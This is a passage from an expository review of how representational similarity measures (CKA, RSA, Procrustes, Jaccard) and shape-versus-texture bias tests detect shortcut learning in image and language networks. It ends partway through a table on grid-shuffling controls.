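Fifteen networks make 105 pairs, of which 30 are same-group pairs, meaning both networks come from the same group. Each measure ranks the pairs from most to least similar. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of pairs so far that are same-group, and recall is the share of the 30 same-group pairs included so far. The benchmark's score is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1.00 if all 30 same-group pairs come before any mixed pair, and a random ranking would score about 30/105, or 0.29.

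A score of 1.00 means that some cut-off would sort the pairs without error. The score doesn't show where that cut-off lies or which group has the shortcut, so an analyst can't convert it into a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for one suspect network.

In the example Klabunde and colleagues give in their main results, CKA and RSA both score 1.00 for ResNet18, a common image classifier, on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. They score only 0.38 and 0.47 for BERT, a language model, on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

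The table adds results from the appendix and two further measures. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. Jaccard similarity finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network and computes the share of the combined list that appears in both.

| Network and data | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
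|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet100 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ViT-L/32, CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| BERT, SST2 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| ALBERT, SST2 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GCN, Flickr | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
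| GraphSAGE, Flickr | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The good result for images is fairly general. The team tested seven image classifiers on two image sets, and both CKA and RSA scored 1.00 in 11 of the 14 combinations. The other three combinations all involved vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. The larger of the two ViTs did worst.

Results for text were much less consistent. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, BERT had middling scores on every measure in the table. SmolLM2, a larger and newer language model, did far better. This may be partly because the BERT networks started from different pretrained versions, so networks in the same group differed in more than their final training. But the ALBERT networks all started from one version, as the SmolLM2 networks did, and ALBERT's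 scores were closer to BERT's than to SmolLM2's.

The choice of activations also affects the scores. The scores in the table use activations from the special position that BERT feeds to the classifier. When the team instead averaged activations over every position in the sentence, CKA on SST2 fell to 0.27, no better than chance.

A measure can score low and still detect some difference between the groups. Klabunde and colleagues also counted how often a same-group pair was more similar than a mixed pair. With CKA, for BERT on SST2, this happened 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

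The image results still make detection look easier than it is. The team kept only groups whose accuracies clearly differed, which removed most of the networks that depended mildly on the dot. The groups also shared the same architecture and underlying pictures, so they differed in little besides the dot. An accuracy test with random dots had separated them before the team computed any similarity scores.

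### Some cues produce more consistent networks than others

Networks that use the same cue do look alike, as the benchmark assumes, but some cues produce much closer agreement than others. *What shapes feature representations?* measured this with synthetic pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. Pairs of networks trained to report shape had an average RSA score of 0.62, while pairs trained to report texture, the harder task, scored only 0.41. Pairs of untrained networks also scored 0.62. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore have flagged the texture networks as different even though they used the same cue.

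The benchmark's score also falls when networks in some groups are more alike than networks in others. Suppose the 20 pairs within the two shortcut groups rank as the most similar, but the 10 pairs of networks without a shortcut rank below every mixed pair. The score then falls to about 0.75, even though the measure has grouped the shortcut networks perfectly. This could easily happen, because shortcuts tend to be easy cues. In a second experiment in *What shapes feature representations?*, networks trained with a reliable easy cue were much more alike than networks that had to use a hard one.

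That experiment also shows how readily networks learn shortcuts. The hard cue, which depended on a combination of inputs, predicted the label 90 percent of the time. The networks already relied more on the easy cue when it was right only 80 percent of the time, so they lost some accuracy by using the cue that was easier to learn.

These experiments do, however, offer some support for comparing similarity structures. When two cues in the pictures predicted the label equally well, the networks strengthened one and often weakened the other. They strengthened colour over shape, and shape over texture. Sometimes the weakened cue was harder to recover from the trained network than from an untrained one, even though it predicted the label perfectly. A network trained to give one kind of answer may therefore discard much of what it doesn't use, and its distances would then follow the cue it does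 use. The match is imperfect because easy cues tend to remain. In the experiment with easy and hard cues, the hard cue was recoverable only when the network was using it, but the easy one could be read fairly accurately even when it had no relation to the label, so an easy cue could cause a false alarm when the network isn't using it.

### Easy cues take up more of the representation

The problem is worse when a network uses several cues at once, because an easy feature then takes up most of the activity even if the network computes a hard one equally well. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* traces this to two causes.

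One explanation is that networks learn easy features first. But the easy feature's share of the activity kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap between the two features' shares narrowed but did not close.

The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. It may represent several intermediate steps strongly and the final answer only weakly. The researchers therefore counted all activity that depended on any combination of the hard feature's inputs. The gap disappeared when they used this broader count and taught the hard feature first.

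The network used the hard feature even though it represented it weakly. The researchers shifted the network's internal activity along the direction that encoded each feature. Shifts along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature, without changing its answers about the easy one unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing answers about the hard feature also took a smaller shift than reversing answers about the easy one. So a cue can fully control an answer even when it accounts for only a small share of the network's activity.

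Rarity has a similar effect. Of two equally difficult features, one present in 10 percent of the training examples took up less of the network's activity than one present in half of them, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both. This makes a cue such as a hospital's metal token hard to detect if it appears in only a few scans, because it will contribute little to the distances even if the network uses it whenever it is there.

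The bias does not always favour the easy feature, which makes it difficult to correct for. The researchers trained two kinds of image classifier to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. Colour was the easiest for both. It also dominated the representation in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape dominated in ResNets, which have extra connections that skip over layers. When the ResNets were given three objects in each picture and a different set of questions, colour and texture dominated instead. Common training settings could also change the result. Small networks trained with the Adam method and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature.

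In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues argue that such comparisons are still informative. A network that computes both features looks like one that computes only the easy feature because the two networks share part of their computation. The comparison may miss the rest, and finding it can require knowing in advance which feature to look for.

The share of activity can also affect what a network learns later. *Learned feature representations* tested classifiers built on top of networks that already represented both features. When both features predicted the new label well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A pretrained model whose similarity structure emphasises backgrounds may therefore classify correctly now but lead to a background shortcut when someone adapts it to a new task.

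### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, evaluate similarity measures for sensitivity and specificity, as one would a medical test. A measure is sensitive if its score changes when a network's abilities change, and specific if its score stays the same when nothing important has changed.

The specificity test compared BERT networks that differed only in their random starting point. A good measure should rate layer 7 of one network as similar to layer 7 of another. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which looks for matching patterns of activity almost regardless of their size, failed this test. It rated the two seventh layers as further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, rating layer 7 of the first network as closer to layer 7 of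 the second than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network.

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components, which are directions of variation in a layer's activity, starting with those with the least variation. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier to judge the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining components. They counted a change as detectable once the altered layer was further from the original than two networks with different random starts were from each other.

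| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier started at 80 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By the time CKA detected the loss, more than half of that 30-point advantage was gone.

The reason lies in the formula for CKA. Suppose two systems have the same components but give them different sizes, a₁, a₂ and so on in one and b₁, b₂ and so on in the other. Linear CKA then reduces to

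Σaᵢ²bᵢ² / √(Σaᵢ⁴ · Σbᵢ⁴)

CKA weights components by the fourth power of their size, so a component ten times as large as another counts ten thousand times as much. In a system with one component of size 10 and twenty of size 1, the small components account for a sixth of the variance. If all twenty are removed, the CKA between the original and reduced systems is still 0.999. Squared Procrustes distance, which runs from 0 to 2 for activity scaled to the same total, rises from 0 to 0.17. If the large component separated animate from inanimate things and a shortcut were encoded in one of the small ones, CKA would be almost useless for finding the shortcut.

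### Predicting failure on shifted data

Deleting components is artificial, so Ding and colleagues also tested whether similarity could predict which networks would fail under new conditions. It could in one case, which used 100 BERT networks that had learned MNLI from the same pretrained model with different random seeds. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on part of HANS, a test made to expose networks that label one sentence as following from another whenever their words overlap. Such a network would get this pair wrong, for example, because "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge".

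The researchers used the network with the best HANS accuracy as the reference and measured how far the others were from it on ordinary MNLI sentences. Networks further from the reference tended to do worse on HANS. The rank correlations, averaged over the 12 layers, were 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. This is the most encouraging result here, because nobody planted the shortcut and the similarity scores did not use the sentences that exposed it. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in the ranks, which is too little to judge a single network by. The researchers also needed the HANS results to choose the reference.

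The measures were less successful in their other tests. For 100 smaller BERT networks that differed in both pretraining and final training, similarity was only weakly correlated with accuracy on sentence pairs involving antonyms (0.20 to 0.24) or numbers (0.03 to 0.12). For 100 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation with accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that differences from pretraining may have masked other differences. Both problems are likely in practice, since developers often compare models with different training histories and similar performance.

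### Choosing a measure

No similarity measure performs best everywhere. Across all six tests in ReSi, which also cover matters such as training on wrong labels, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, did best for images. Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes because it was seldom far behind the best measure, and it consistently ranked in the top half in ReSi.

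A measure's success on one task also doesn't reliably predict its success on another. Two of the measures in ReSi ordered the layers of a GraphSAGE network perfectly but scored only 0.43 on the shortcut test for the same network. For the GCN network on Flickr, Jaccard separated the groups perfectly, but CKA detected no difference between them.

Using several measures together may help. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combines them into a single similarity graph. This graph recovered known groupings of models and brain regions better than any single measure. But those groupings, such as families of models, are much broader distinctions than whether a network learned a shortcut. The combined graph also doesn't show which property of the representations produced a grouping, so analysts still need the separate measures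 to identify it.

Procrustes and PWCCA are harder to apply to human similarity judgments because they need coordinates for each item. The judgments give distances between items, so an analyst would first have to estimate the coordinates from them. RSA and Jaccard can work directly from a table of similarities, and so can CKA if the table is suitably scaled. Jaccard is worth trying because it uses only each item's closest neighbours, so the broad distinctions that dominate CKA should affect it less.

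None of these measures identifies the shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) addresses this by comparing which image regions two networks rely on, instead of comparing their internal activity. Its method ranks the regions by how much they contribute to the suspect network's answer, then does the same for a network trained to recognise a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. If the rankings agree, the suspect network may be using that attribute. The method can show where the cue is, but only after someone has chosen an attribute to test.

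### From a reference network to a person

All these experiments compare networks with other networks, not with human judgments. The researchers knew which networks had the shortcut or could find out by testing them. High scores in ReSi therefore do not show that human judgments would reveal the same shortcuts.

The main difficulty is choosing a baseline. Ding and colleagues could call a change detectable when it exceeded the distance between two networks with different random starts. When networks are compared with people, the equivalent baseline is the distance between human judgments and networks known to have no shortcut, which will be larger and more variable. The convolutional networks and ResNets that reported colour, texture and shape correctly had very different representations, so they can't both have matched people closely. A threshold strict enough to catch a coloured-dot shortcut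 might also flag one of them.

People have one advantage over a reference network, which must be trained on data without the shortcut. Such data may be hard to find for a cue like the grass behind cows, but people asked to sort the photographs by animal will ignore the grass, however many cows they have seen on it.

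## Images that set shape against texture

The best-known comparison between networks and people tests only two cues, shape and texture, and measures classification rather than similarity. The viewer sees a picture with the shape of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and has to name the object. People mostly answer "cat", but in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) found that standard image classifiers mostly answer "elephant".

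### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues began by removing cues from images. Their four networks recognised ordinary and greyscale photographs of objects about as well as people did, but fell well behind people on black silhouettes and further behind on outlines. However, a network trained on photographs might fail on outline drawings simply because its training included none.

The team therefore made pictures that looked broadly like photographs but combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another while keeping its layout. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and the textures from 48 other pictures, both spread evenly over 16 classes such as cat, bear, bottle and clock. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. Bottles have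 no distinctive surface, so the "bottle texture" was a picture crowded with bottles.

The cue-conflict set had 1,280 images, five for each combination of shape class and texture class. The team left out of the scoring the 80 images whose shape and texture classes were the same. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly, so a texture answer couldn't simply result from a network being unable to recognize the original object.

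Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The networks chose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which the researchers mapped onto the same 16. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither class don't count, and both people and networks gave a good many of those.

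| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as the first group had. Those told to ignore shape and name the texture still often named the shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find shape extremely hard to ignore, though the textures may also have been hard to recognise.

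Networks may rely on texture because it is enough to classify pictures. A BagNet is a network that pools evidence only from small patches of a picture, so it can't learn an object's overall shape. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ImageNet pictures.

To stop networks from relying on texture, the team repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, but most of the shape survived. On this Stylized-ImageNet, the same kind of BagNet reached 10 percent accuracy, while a ResNet-50 reached 79 percent. Training on these pictures raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent, so its preference for texture had come from the training data, not the network's design.

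After the change, the network's first guess was right for 60.2 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, down from 76.1 percent. Training on both sets together gave 74.6 percent, and a further round on ordinary pictures brought this to 76.7 percent.

### Answers and distances

Shape bias is measured only from a network's final answers, whereas RSA and CKA depend on the distances between images in its internal representations. If swapping an image's texture changes the answer, texture affects the answer, which distances alone can't establish. But someone has to suspect texture first and build the images, and the network must already be able to classify the objects in them.

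Another limit is that the test shows only which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, which they rarely do in ordinary photographs. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, distinguish this preference from reliance, which is how much recognition of ordinary pictures depends on each cue. They point out that a network's intermediate layers can still encode shape even when texture decides the answer. Such a network might represent an elephant-skinned cat as similar to other cats and still label it an elephant. Experiments that weaken one cue at a time have led to opposing conclusions about reliance in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) and in Jiang and colleagues' paper.

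Cue-conflict images would also suit a similarity comparison, because each shape appears equally often with each of the other textures. If distances are set to 0 or 1, as in the four photographs of cows and camels, the shape and texture distances correlate at −0.01 over the 1,200 images. A network that grouped the images only by texture would therefore score about zero against people who grouped them by shape.

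People may not group these images by shape, however. The 95.9 percent figure for people comes from a task in which they named objects. If they were asked which pictures look alike, they might well put everything with elephant skin together.

A model's agreement with people can fall on one kind of test as it rises on another. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed one version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, through 65 rounds of training. At each stage they measured its texture bias on the cue-conflict images. They also showed it photographs alongside damaged copies and checked whether the distance the model measured between each pair matched people's ratings of the damage.

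As CLIP came to answer more by shape, as people do, its distances matched human ratings of damaged photographs less well. Its reliance on texture and its match with the ratings both peaked early in training and then declined, and the two curves had a correlation of 0.85. This is a single training run, and any two curves that decline together will correlate. Rating damage to a photograph is also a different task from judging which objects are alike. Still, a developer who tracked only one of these measures would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

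### Scores of later models

Replacing convolutional networks with vision transformers raises the score only modestly if the training pictures stay the same. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 27 and 34 percent for two transformers trained on ImageNet, compared with roughly 20 percent for ResNet-50.

Training on captions makes a bigger difference. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found a shape bias of about 60 percent in a large CLIP transformer. They also tested vision-language models, which connect an image encoder such as CLIP to a language model. These averaged 61.6 percent when choosing from a list of labels and 63.9 percent when describing the picture freely. Adding the language model shifted the score a little in either direction. LLaVA v1.5 13B scored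 4.2 points above its own image encoder, while Emu2-Chat scored 9.5 points below its encoder.

Gavrikov and colleagues also moved the score between 49 and 72 percent, with little effect on accuracy, by using prompts that emphasised shape or texture. The encoder evidently passes on both cues, and the language model uses one. This makes it hard to infer the preferred cue from the encoder's distances, because the encoder receives only the picture and its similarity structure would be the same under every prompt.

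Researchers keep finding other ways to raise the score. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models that can generate images favour shape much more than ordinary convolutional networks do, though the result varies a lot between object classes. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language to guide an image encoder's training shifts the encoder markedly towards shape.

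Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a network partly to imitate a second network trained on event-camera data. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so their output consists largely of edges. The imitating network's answers shifted substantially towards shape, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9 to 69.7 percent. Kihara and colleagues call this a change of preference, not proof that the network depends less on texture.

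### Training with an infant's eyesight

The highest scores in this group of studies come from networks whose early training images imitate infant vision. Newborns see only blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless images, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25 and used them to schedule changes to the training images.

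Each round of training represents a certain number of months of age. The program blurs the picture to match a viewer's acuity at that age, fades its colours towards grey and removes patterns too faint for the viewer to detect. To remove these patterns, it splits the picture into waves of different widths and deletes the weak ones. All testing uses normal, sharp pictures.

Lu and colleagues tried many schedules and used three of them with ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34 percent and classified 63.0 percent of pictures correctly. The mildest schedule raised shape bias to 70 percent and accuracy to 65.0 percent. The middle schedule raised shape bias to 83 percent but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The strongest raised shape bias to 90 percent, the same as four-year-old children. The middle schedule also raised shape bias in eight other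 model designs, including two vision transformers.

Blur mattered less than earlier work had suggested. Networks trained with only the development of contrast sensitivity reached a shape bias of 73 percent, against 41 percent for those trained with only the development of acuity. Shuffling the ages, so that the network was trained on the same kinds of degraded image in random order, resulted in a lower shape bias.

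The same study gives a direct example of a mismatch between a network's answers and its similarity structure. It used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which a scene such as a forest or a bank of clouds hides a larger shape such as a teapot. Lu and colleagues plotted each network's activity so that pictures that produced similar activity lay close together. In the networks trained on the developmental schedule, the pictures clustered by hidden shape. In a ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures, they clustered mostly by scene, as they did in an ordinary ResNet-50 and in CLIP.

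The stylized network had one of the higher shape biases on the standard cue-conflict test, yet it still organised these pictures by their scenery. Consistent with the plot, it named the hidden shape in only 14 percent of pictures, compared with 36 percent for the strongest developmental schedule and 9 percent for the ordinary network. If people grouped the pictures by hidden shape, comparing the network's similarities with theirs would reveal a problem that its cue-conflict score did not. The plots are only suggestive, because they reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which distorts the larger distances, and they include no human judgments.

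### What is wrong with the old images

Kim and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict images are too flawed to support the scores that researchers have based on them. They first object that the images don't cleanly separate shape from texture. Style transfer defines "content" and "style" by the internal activity of a network, which may not match what people mean by shape and texture. For example, a texture made from a crowd of clocks still contains many clock shapes.

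They checked this by comparing networks' per-class performance across different kinds of picture. Performance on the supposed shape cue correlated with performance on edges but not on silhouettes, so the cue reflected local contours more than overall form. Performance on the supposed texture cue correlated with performance on shapes, as it would if shape information had leaked into that cue.

Style transfer also gives no control over the strength of each cue. In one image, a keyboard repainted with elephant skin is no longer recognisable as a keyboard, so the answer "elephant" is not evidence that a network favours texture over shape.

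Another complaint is that the formula ignores how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures right has a shape bias of 80 percent, and so does one that gets 80 percent of shapes and 20 percent of textures right. Shape bias can also rise without any improvement in shape recognition. If a network names the shape in 20 percent of images and the texture in 60 percent, its shape bias is 25 percent. If damage then cuts the texture figure to 20 percent, its shape bias doubles to 50 percent. Gavrikov and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every picture it would otherwise have classified by texture.

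Kim and colleagues observed something close to this when they stored the weights of ResNets at decreasing precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy fell, but shape bias on the old images rose. It is implausible that rounding the weights taught the networks to see more like people.

The last objection is that the scoring restricts which answers a network can give. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, but the scoring allows only "cat" and "dog", its answer is recorded as "cat" even though it would have chosen "rabbit". Averaged over convolutional networks, restricting the labels raised accuracy on the cue-conflict images from 4 to 20 percent for shape and from 21 to 30 percent for texture. This objection is weaker than the others because the people in the original experiment also had only 16 icons to choose from, so giving the networks 1,000 options would make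 the comparison less equal.

### REFINED-BIAS

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has no mixed images. It has 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. For a shape image, a program cuts out the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it takes patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. Each class has 300 images, making 6,000 in all.

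The score also changes. All 1,000 labels are allowed, and a network gets partial credit for ranking the right one highly. If the right label for image i comes in place rᵢ on the network's list, its sensitivity to a cue over N images is

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Shape and texture have separate sensitivity scores, so a network can do well or badly on both. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities gives a new preference score.

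Kim and colleagues recruited 88 participants to check that people could recognise the cues. Of these, 66 judged the new images and 22 judged the old ones. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree no more often than by chance.

| Images and cue | Correct answers | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Old, shape | 78% | 0.73 |
| Old, texture | 42% | 0.29 |
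| New, shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| New, texture | 87% | 0.80 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new images. Participants shown the old images had to identify two classes from a mixture, while those shown the new ones saw a single cue, from a class chosen because that cue is distinctive. Even so, 42 percent is a poor result for people who were looking specifically for the texture.

Part of the gap between people's 95.9 percent shape bias and a neutral 50 percent may come from the images, because their shapes are easier to recognise than their textures. A viewer with no preference who named each cue in proportion to how often people can recognise it would have a shape bias of 78/(78 + 42), or 65 percent. The measured figure is far higher, so people probably do prefer shape. The difficulty of recognising the textures could also help explain why people told to name the texture so often failed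 to.

### How the ranking changes

Kim and colleagues scored 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in their training. Four of them show how much the choice of test matters.

| Training | Old shape bias | New shape sensitivity | New texture sensitivity | New shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary and stylized pictures | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
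| Blended and partly erased pictures | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Adversarial training exposes a network to pictures with small changes designed to fool it. The adversarially trained network in the table had the highest shape bias of all 32 on the old images and the lowest shape sensitivity on the new ones. The network trained on blended and partly erased pictures had a lower shape bias than the ordinary ResNet-50 but the highest shape sensitivity of all. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, also found that adversarial and stylized training raised shape bias with little or no gain on their own test of shape.

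The ordinary ResNet-50, the standard example of a texture-biased network, shows almost no preference between shape and texture on the new measure. The measure does detect a texture preference where one must exist, as in the BagNet with the smallest patches, which has a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72.

Kim and colleagues take the reversals as evidence that the old test is misleading. That is fair about recognising shapes, but the new results don't explain the old ones. Texture sensitivity fell only from 0.57 in the ordinary network to 0.50 in the adversarially trained one, and shape sensitivity fell by more. Neither change would raise the old ratio from 0.22 to 0.74. The adversarially trained network apparently classifies by shape much more often when shape and texture compete in the same picture, even though it is worse at recognising a shape on its own.

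The two tests measure different things. REFINED-BIAS shows what a network can recognise from each cue alone. None of its images combines a shape cue with a texture cue, and the two kinds of cue come from different classes, so it can't show what the network would do with an hourglass covered in strawberry skin. This makes it less useful for detecting shortcuts, which requires knowing which rule a network follows when several are available.

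The new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, also depends on which classes it includes. When the team added classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the effects they expected from shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. They also used their expectations about training as the main check on the benchmark. They assumed that adversarial training should not change a model's preference between shape and texture, and when REFINED-BIAS showed no change, they counted that as evidence for the benchmark.

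### Is a low shape bias a shortcut?

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on ImageNet may use texture as a shortcut. Texture clearly fits part of the definition, because a rule based on it works on the standard test but fails when conditions change. Their ordinary ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five guesses for 92.9 percent of normal pictures but only 16.4 percent of stylized ones.

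The definition also requires the cue to be unintended. Texture differs from grass here because it is part of the object, as a strawberry's skin is part of the strawberry. People gave the right answer for 87 percent of the texture images in REFINED-BIAS, and no one would call their use of texture a shortcut. A network that labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant has used normally valid evidence on an image designed to make that evidence misleading. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Photographs from a wildlife camera will never include such a cat, but a program that has to recognise animals in drawings and statues needs to use shape.

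Resistance to image damage such as noise, blur and bad weather is better evidence than ImageNet accuracy, and it doesn't follow shape bias closely. On a standard set of such corruptions, Geirhos and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 had an error score of 76.7 (lower is better). The version trained only on stylized pictures, which had a shape bias of 81 percent, scored 77.3. The version trained on both kinds of picture did best, at 69.3, although Kim and colleagues put its shape bias at only 37 percent. Learning to use shape as well as texture seems to have helped more than giving up texture.

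Treating a low score as a warning would therefore flag models far too often. A cut-off at 88 percent, the average for children aged four to six, would flag every vision-language model that Gavrikov and colleagues tested with multiple-choice questions, since the highest score was 73.8 percent. None of these experiments independently established which models depended harmfully on texture, so the number of false flags cannot be calculated.

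A high shape-bias score is weak evidence that a network does not rely on other shortcuts. The objects in the cue-conflict images came from photographs with white backgrounds, so the test would not detect a network that identifies cows by the grass around them.

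## Removing or rearranging cues

Cue-conflict images measure which cue a network prefers, not how much its accuracy depends on each. A network that calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant might still recognise an ordinary cat with its fur smoothed away. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* measures this dependence by damaging one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and counting the mistakes. Doshi and colleagues tested whether networks can use overall shape at all, using pairs of pictures made from the same pieces in different arrangements.

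### Texture in the background, silhouettes on the buttons

The Berlin team object to the cue-conflict experiment partly because its textures contain bits of shape, as Kim and colleagues also found. The Berlin team also object that style transfer repaints the whole picture, so elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. Convolutional networks combine evidence from the whole picture, so the texture class has an advantage simply because it fills more of the image.

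Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on a version of the images with the background texture removed. Shape bias rose consistently and substantially, by about as much as it does from training on stylized pictures. Some of the increase may instead have occurred because a plain background makes the object's outline easier to see.

The Berlin team's remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons showing each class's silhouette. Someone unsure whether to answer "cat" or "elephant" might have picked the icon that matched the outline in the picture. The team used written names in their own experiment but didn't repeat the cue-conflict test with names, so nobody knows how much the icons contributed to people's shape bias of 95.9 percent.

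### Damaging one cue at a time

The Berlin team damaged shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid disturbs the overall layout, which they call global shape. A 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels, which they call local shape. They damaged texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur but leaves most outlines sharp. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

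The test set had 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 classes. Most were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and the participant then chose one of the 16 class names or "not clear". The networks classified the same images, and their answers counted as correct only if the right class received more than half of the total probability.

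The table gives retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the damaged images divided by accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | Global shape damaged | Local shape damaged | Texture damaged | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
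| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. The team conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the apparent preference for texture on cue-conflict images may come from local shapes that style transfer carries over. When they repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, damaging local shape reduced accuracy more than damaging texture did for 88 percent of the classes. Zebra, guacamole and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

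The same ResNet-50 design kept 62 percent of its accuracy when trained with a modern recipe that includes longer training and more varied image alterations, so the weakness isn't built into convolutional networks. Modern training didn't always help, though, as EfficientNet shows. CLIP came closest to people across all conditions combined.

Whether these results refute the claim that networks are texture-biased depends on whether texture is compared with other cues or the network is compared with people. The standard ResNet-50 depended less on texture than on local shape. But removing texture reduced its accuracy by 20 percent and people's by only 2 percent, so the network depended on texture much more than people did. It also depended more on local shape than people did.

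### Was the damage equal?

The shuffling probably did more damage than the filter, which would make it unfair to compare 80 percent with 28 percent. When the Berlin team checked their methods with simple measures of fine detail and edges, the filter left about 52 percent of the original texture score, while 6-by-6 shuffling left only 18 percent of the shape score.

Shuffling also adds hard lines where the pieces of a picture meet. In a control experiment, the team copied these lines onto photographs without moving any pieces.

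| Network, 8-by-8 grid | Retained accuracy, lines only | Retained accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
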